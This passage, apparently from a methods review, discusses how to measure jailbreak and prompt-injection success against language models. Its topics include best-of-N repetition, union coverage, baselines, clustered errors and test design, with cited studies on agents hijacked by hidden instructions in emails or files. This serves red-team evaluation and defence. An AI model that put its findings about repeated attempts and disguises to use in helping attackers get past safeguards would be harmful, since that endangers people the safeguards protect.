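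CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows how much repeated attempts can raise the measured success rate. The testers tried to make an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful or unauthorised tasks by hiding instructions in material it would read, such as an email or file. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to practically 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time.

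The spread of success probabilities across requests can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of the settings, including temperature, that control how randomly the model chooses words, and collected 49 answers per request under each combination. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the success probability of many requests and raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it. Those small increases hardly affect the average but greatly raise the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

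Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the results of many attempts from a few. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

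$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter $a$ sets how quickly the remaining requests give way. If $a$ is 0.4, for example, doubling the number of attempts reduces the share of requests still without a success by about a quarter.

They tested predictions for 1,000 attempts on 159 requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. With data from 100 attempts per request, their method's predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^N$, was off by 12. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

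Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to a request's letters succeeded less often on the first attempt than jailbreaks written by a model trained for that purpose. By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead. After 1,000, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model's jailbreaks. A ranking of attacks therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

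### Comparisons with unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison that did not account for this. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 31% for an established attack and 89% for their own. The established attack spent 500 steps searching for text to add to the request, and the researchers then collected one answer to the final prompt. Their own attack left the request unchanged but varied the model's settings. It produced 392 answers per request (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

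The 31% is a single-attempt success rate, while the 89% is close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts succeeded. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would easily exceed 31% over 392 attempts. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also testing 392 of the prompts that the established attack produced during its search. The new attack might still have the higher success rate, but the published figures aren't enough to establish that.

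Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. On Vicuna 7B, with Qwen3 as the judge, automated rephrasing succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one answer. When the fictional scenario had five answers and rephrasing had one search of up to five rounds, the fictional scenario's success rate rose to 66% and rephrasing's fell to 16%.

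The change also removed four of the rephrasing attack's five starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. A limit of five answers doesn't equalise compute either, because rephrasing needs extra model calls to rewrite prompts and check for refusals. Still, five independent searches, each with a 16% success rate, would succeed at least once about 58% of the time. That is close to the original 64%, so running fewer searches could explain most of the drop.

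The same issue affects tests of current models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed disguises produced 80 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts, or 0.17% of attempts. An attack that searches through a tree of possible prompts, guided by the model's answers, succeeded on 667 requests, or 8.5% of the requests. Based on these percentages, the search looks about 50 times as effective.

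But the factor of 50 compares different quantities, because Franco counts a whole search as one attempt and each fixed disguise as a separate attempt. The 80 successes can involve at most 80 different requests, so the six disguises together succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests. If their successes overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be about 0.2%. Per request, the search is therefore at least eight times as effective as the six disguises combined, and possibly much more.

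### Asking the plain request again

To count as effective, a set of disguises should also produce an unsafe answer more often than asking the original request the same number of times. Suppose a model answers a plain request unsafely 5% of the time, and none of eleven disguises changes that rate. Over eleven independent attempts, union coverage would be about 43%. Subtracting a single-attempt baseline of 5% would make the disguises appear to add 38 percentage points when they have no effect. The MLCommons Resilience Gap avoids this problem because it uses the mean instead of the union.

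Chouldechova and colleagues ran the repeated-request control with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% isn't meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature to 2.0, far higher than in ordinary use, and many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. The result is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 is dangerous when asked repeatedly, but good evidence that we can learn little about a jailbreak from a high union rate without this control.

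Nguyen and colleagues used more ordinary conditions. They asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 plain requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found any successes. With 100 answers, keyword matching found at least one success for 100% of requests, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%. As judged by Qwen3, none of their eight jailbreaks had a success rate above 30% on this model, though each had fewer than 100 answers per request.

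If every request had the same success probability, a rate of 0.7% per answer would be enough to give a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A test with one answer to each of the 50 requests would then have about a 71% chance of recording no successes. A baseline rate of zero therefore doesn't rule out a substantial risk from a persistent user.

False alarms from the judge accumulate in the same way, so a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per answer could produce the entire 50%. One of the researchers read answers and estimated that about 42% of the requests had really succeeded. This suggests that most of Qwen3's successes were genuine, but the check was informal and had no written criteria.

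Repeating the plain request as a control shows whether disguising it achieves more than extra attempts would. Repeating the best variant shows whether using several disguises achieves more than using one of them several times. Both controls need the same model settings and number of answers as the attack. Testers should also report the usual single-attempt baseline so that readers can see how much repetition contributes.

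### When union coverage is the right measure

The main argument for union coverage is that an attacker usually needs only one success. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can try 20 disguised versions of the request and ignore 19 refusals. Programs can make these attempts cheaply. CAISI concludes that testing several attempts may give more realistic estimates where repeated attacks are possible. Maple and colleagues also recommend union coverage to developers deciding which requests to protect, because a fix aimed at the best single variant could miss requests that succeed only in other variants.

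The main argument against union coverage is that it depends on the size of the test. If a model has a 0.5% chance of failing on each independent attempt, its union coverage will be about 10% with 20 attempts and 92% with 500. A company could therefore make its model look safer by testing fewer variants, and a researcher could make an attack look stronger by testing more. Union coverage is comparable between tests only if they use the same number of attempts, and preferably the same variants.

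Union coverage isn't always large, however. Opus 4.8 stayed at or below 1% over Franco's six disguises, which is evidence that those disguises rarely work on it. A low union is also more reassuring than a low mean, because the mean can be low even when one of the disguises works.

The measure also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy with a hateful speech, but someone without expertise may not know which of 20 sets of technical instructions would work. A company that monitors its service may also block the account before the twentieth attempt. In those cases, union coverage over the whole test set overstates the risk, and a union over the first few attempts would be more realistic.

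Some attackers, such as a person automating scam messages, instead need a prompt that works nearly every time. Monteuuis and colleagues extend their unanimity rule to this case by sending a prompt several times and requiring a harmful answer each time. This replaces the maximum in the union formula with a minimum. If a prompt produces a harmful answer half the time, ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one success, but only a 0.1% chance of all succeeding. Which measure to use therefore depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

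### What to report together

Testers can avoid choosing a single number of attempts by reporting how coverage grows. Feng and colleagues describe a suitable formula from research on code generation, where programmers may let a model try a task several times. For a request with $c_i$ successes among $K$ recorded attempts, the chance that a random selection of $m$ of them includes at least one success is

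$$1 - \frac{\binom{K-c_i}{m}}{\binom{K}{m}}.$$

Averaging this over all requests gives the expected union for $m$ attempts. The formula also works when each attempt is a different variant. In the table at the start of this section, it gives 25% for one variant, 50% for two and 75% for three. The mean is the formula's value for one variant, and the union is its value for all of them.

Testers can use this to compare test sets of different sizes. For example, they could compare an attack with 36 configurations to one with nine by calculating the expected union for nine configurations of each. A model like the one from Feng and colleagues is useful for extending the curve beyond the number of attempts recorded, which the formula can't do.

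Calculating the union, the share of requests that succeed with at least one variant, requires the result for every request and variant, but most papers publish only the rate for each variant. From the rates of 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral, a reader can tell only that the union lies between 69% and 100%. Storing the individual results takes little extra work, since the testers have already collected and judged the answers.

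For the rewriting attack on Mistral, a useful summary would give the mean over the three-round runs (59%), the best single rate (69%) and the union over three attempts (88%), along with the list of variants and the number of answers each attempt can use. It would also need the union for the plain request asked the same number of times and the union for repeated runs of the best variant, neither of which Maple and colleagues report. Without these two figures, a reader can see how many requests an attacker could get answered, but not how much of that comes from the disguises and how much from asking again.

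## How many requests and how many variants

SORRY-Bench has 8,800 variants, but they come from only 440 requests. A model that helps with one disguised version of a request will often help with others, so a second version adds less information than a new request would. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would estimate the average equally precisely. For $N$ variants in total, with $m$ variants of each request, it is

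$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same request. It is 0 if one variant's result doesn't help to predict the others, and 1 if all variants of a request succeed or fail together.

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 8,800 variants give about as much information as 1,313 independent tests. At an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, the standard error (the typical size of chance errors) is then 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.43. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side, widens from about ±0.8 points to ±2.2.

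Adding more variants of the same requests soon helps very little. Going from 20 to 40 variants per request raises the effective sample size only from 1,313 to 1,386, and no number of variants can raise it above the number of requests divided by $\rho$, which is 1,467 for this set of requests. Doubling the number of requests, with 20 variants each, doubles the effective sample size to 2,627.

Large test sets can therefore give much less precise estimates than their size suggests. The set in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has 173,743 translated variants in 60 languages, all made from 200 requests. With the same assumed correlation, they would give about as much precision as 665 independent tests.

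### Measuring the correlation

Testers don't have to guess $\rho$, because they can calculate the standard error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If $x_{ik}$ is the result for variant $k$ of request $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all $N$ results, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_k\sum_{l\neq k}(x_{ik}-\bar{x})(x_{il}-\bar{x}).$$

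The added term is large when results for variants of the same request tend to be above or below the average together. If every request has the same transformations, testers can get nearly the same answer more simply by averaging the results for each request and calculating the ordinary standard error of those 440 averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates clustered and paired calculations of this kind.

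Miller tried the method on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, which is structured like a set of translated requests. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. A reasonable starting assumption is therefore 0.3, although refusals may be more or less correlated than correct answers.

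Evidence from jailbreaks also suggests large differences between prompts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) estimated these differences after controlling for the model, attack strategy and topic. If a typical prompt succeeded 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier would succeed about 63% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder about 4%. These prompts differ in both their wording and what they ask for, so the figures don't give $\rho$ for a family of variants.

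### Disguises outside the test set

The calculation so far treats the 20 transformations as the only ones of interest. If the testers want to know how a model handles disguises in general, the choice of transformations is another source of error. For $S$ requests and $T$ transformations, with every combination tested once, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is roughly

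$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{transformations}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{S\,T}.$$

The first variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}$, measures how much requests differ in difficulty, and $\sigma^2_{\text{transformations}}$ measures how much transformations differ in strength. The remaining variance covers random variation between answers and cases where a particular transformation suits a particular request. Adding requests shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one.

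The family averages for Claude Opus 4.8 in the SORRY-Bench audit show how large the middle term can be. They ranged from 0.8% for ciphers to 47.9% for persuasion. If every transformation had exactly its family's average, the standard deviation across the 20 would be about 18 points. The middle term alone then gives a standard error of

$$\frac{18.1}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}.$$

Combining this with the 1.1 points from the earlier calculation gives a total standard error of 4.2 points. Ten times as many requests would lower it only to 4.1. The 21.0% average, as an estimate for disguises in general, therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%.

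Even this is optimistic, because it ignores differences within families and treats the 20 transformations as a random sample, although they came from earlier research. Transformations in the same family also tend to have similar success rates, just as variants of the same request do. If the four families are the independent draws, the standard error is about 10 points, and four draws are too few to learn much from about disguises in general.

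Comparing two models on the same transformations removes some of this error, because a disguise that works well on one model often works well on the other. Opus's average was 7.6 points above GPT-5.5's. The choice of transformations gives that difference a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 if the testers had used a separate set of 20 for each model. If we treat families of transformations as the independent draws, the standard error rises to about 8, so these results are weak evidence that Opus is more vulnerable to disguises in general. They are much stronger evidence about persuasion, where the difference was 31 points.

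Wording matters much less in some other kinds of test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a variance formula that also includes terms for judges and temperature. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, four wordings of the instructions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Those rewordings were meant to leave performance unchanged, whereas people design jailbreaks to change it.

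Messing also shows in simulations that intervals without such a term become less reliable as the test grows. They narrow with each added question while the omitted error stays the same size, so they contain the true value less and less often.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose testers can collect at most 8,800 answers from one model. The table uses the spread between transformations for Opus and again assumes that $\rho$ is 0.3. The first column of errors applies if only the tested transformations matter, and the second applies if the result should also hold for untested ones.

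| Design | Standard error, tested disguises only | Standard error, disguises in general |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 requests, 4 transformations | 0.6 points | 9.1 points |
| 440 requests, 20 transformations | 1.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 110 requests, 80 transformations | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 440 requests, 80 transformations, 20 per request | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |

For a complete table of requests and transformations, the best split for a general claim follows from minimising the variance formula with $S \times T$ held constant:

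$$\frac{S}{T} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{transformations}}}.$$

Here the ratio is about 1.5, which gives roughly 115 requests and 76 transformations, far more transformations than most studies use. *MMJailBench* (2026), for example, tests models that also read images by combining 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them. That is enough to compare those six framings, but if they differed as much as the disguises did for Opus, the choice of framings alone would add a standard error of about 7 points to any general rate. *MMJailBench* describes the framings as probes, not an exhaustive collection.

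The last design in the table does better than the others because it doesn't test every combination. It pairs each request with 20 of the 80 transformations and each transformation with 110 requests. But two transformations aren't tested on exactly the same requests, so comparisons between them are less precise, and testers can't directly calculate union coverage over all 80.

A set of human-written jailbreaks in HarmBench has this sparse structure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 1,212 of its prompts, which cover about 4% of the possible combinations of 300 requests and 91 templates. They could still estimate how difficult each request was and how strong each template was, because requests and templates recur across prompts. After they subtracted both effects, the remaining pattern was much more similar between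 two models built on the same pretrained model than between models from separate training runs. The remainder therefore partly reflects a real tendency of particular templates to work with particular requests on a given model, and sampling more answers to the same prompts won't average that tendency away.

All these designs need transformations that differ in kind. Testing eighty versions of persuasion would measure a model's vulnerability to persuasion very precisely, but most of the uncertainty about other kinds of transformation would remain.

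#### When to repeat answers

Repeating answers reduces only the random variation between answers to the same question. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 440 requests and 20 transformations, the whole remainder term contributes about 0.3 points, so repeating answers would barely make the overall average more precise.

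Collecting several answers per request helps more in a small test that compares similar models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* includes an experiment on whether extra training could make a small reasoning model safer. In two runs with one answer per request and the same recorded settings, one training method appeared to raise the unsafe rate by 3.0 points in the first run and lower it by 5.5 in the second. With eight answers to each of 200 requests, the estimated change was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.6.

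The main reason to test a variant repeatedly is to catch rare failures. If a variant succeeds 0.5% of the time, testers need about 600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A budget of 8,800 answers would cover only 14 variants this thoroughly, so it makes sense to reserve this much repetition for the most dangerous requests. If none of $n$ independent answers is a success, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about $3/n$.

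#### Spending on judges

Testers can also spend part of the budget on more judges, although averaging over judges can't remove an error that they share. Messing had three judges rate 141 answers that four leading models gave to safety prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average. Messing projected that using three judges instead of one, each with three versions of its instructions, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions and eight repetitions would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

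These findings come from ordinary safety prompts, so the best division may differ for jailbreaks. Messing's general advice is to run a small pilot that varies each factor, estimate the variances, and then decide which factors to sample more. For a jailbreak test, the pilot would need perhaps 50 requests, a few transformations from every family and at least two judges.

### The cost of fine detail

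Maple and colleagues used only 24 seed requests per hazard, so the MLCommons baseline rate of 1.56% for violent crimes comes from three unsafe answers out of 192. If all 192 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 4.5%. If different models' answers to the same request had a correlation of 0.3, the 192 would carry only as much information as about 62 independent answers, and the upper limit would rise to about 8.5%. One more answer judged unsafe, rightly or wrongly, would have raised the rate by a third.

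The main finding for this category still holds, because these errors can't easily explain a rise to 16.67% under disguise. Comparisons between hazards under disguise are much weaker. Each of those rates uses 2,112 answers (24 requests, 11 attacks and eight models), but if answers to the same request had a correlation of only 0.1, the full set would provide about as much information as 218 independent tests, and the standard error would be about 2.6 points. If all eleven hazards had the same true rate, chance alone would then produce a difference of about 8 points between the highest and the lowest, which is what Maple and colleagues observed. Their data therefore give little reason to think that intellectual property is more vulnerable under disguise than child sexual exploitation.

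Comparing hazards properly takes many more requests, since each hazard has its own. Testers need about 1,000 effective tests per hazard to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 17.5% and 22.5% in one model, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 11 attacks and a correlation of 0.3, each request provides 2.75 effective tests, so they would need about 365 requests per hazard instead of 24. Eleven hazards would require more than 44,000 answers.

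Results for one model and one hazard are even less certain, because the baseline then has 24 answers and each one changes the rate by more than 4 percentage points. A model with no unsafe answers among the 24 could still have a true rate of up to about 12%.

The small number of requests is one reason Maple and colleagues could not give adequate margins of error for these results and so withheld them. They describe the release as a design study, a first run meant to show which parts of the process contribute the most variance. They identify the 24-request baseline as the smallest sample in the benchmark and the easiest to enlarge.

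### Chance findings in large tables

A more detailed table is also more likely to contain striking results that are due to chance. The SORRY-Bench audit has 340 combinations of model and transformation. If no transformation had any real effect, and testers compared each combination with the plain requests at the usual 5% significance level, they would still expect about 17 to appear significant. Someone looking for the most surprising figure in the table would probably pick one of these.

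The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 340 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00015, and a difference must be about 3.8 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 2. This roughly doubles the smallest effect that testers can detect. They would still detect the largest effects in the audit, such as the 78-point rise for Qwen2.5-1.5B under misrepresentation, but would miss many moderate ones.

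The audit applied this correction to six comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models or settings. The threshold was 0.0083, and two of the six had p-values above it (0.0090 and 0.0535). The audit acknowledges that the count of six leaves out other analyses the researchers ran while developing the study. Testers can avoid much of this problem by naming a few main comparisons before they see any results and treating everything else as a lead to follow up.

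Another protection is to use separate data for finding and measuring an effect. To measure how often a model's most effective prompts worked, Chang and colleagues picked the top tenth using half of the answers, then scored those prompts on the other half. This removes the effect of lucky answers, but both halves contain the same requests. To show that a template works best on new requests, testers would have to split the requests instead.

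### Another training run, another ranking

Chang and colleagues also studied a source of random variation that testing more requests or variants cannot reduce. They took small models trained on 25 different collections of text, with three training runs for each collection. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training in two different orders, which produced 150 models.

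Of the 91 templates, the same one was best on both models in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of the later training, compared with 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same text. Some of this disagreement comes from small samples, since each template had 5 to 24 prompts. But sampling error affects both kinds of pair, so it doesn't explain why the second figure is so much lower. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order was reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a separate run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run.

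The overall success rate also varied between training runs. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections of text using one model from each, they ranked them in a different order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. Using three training runs per collection instead of one would lower the standard error of a collection's average from 3.44 points to 1.99.

The template that works best on one model may not work best on another model trained in the same way. This matters a great deal for claims about a type of model or training method, but not for a company that only wants to know how its own finished model responds.

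The largest of these models had one billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, so the effect may be larger or smaller in those systems. The judge also missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The difference between the two kinds of pair remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, so the judge's errors are unlikely to have caused it.
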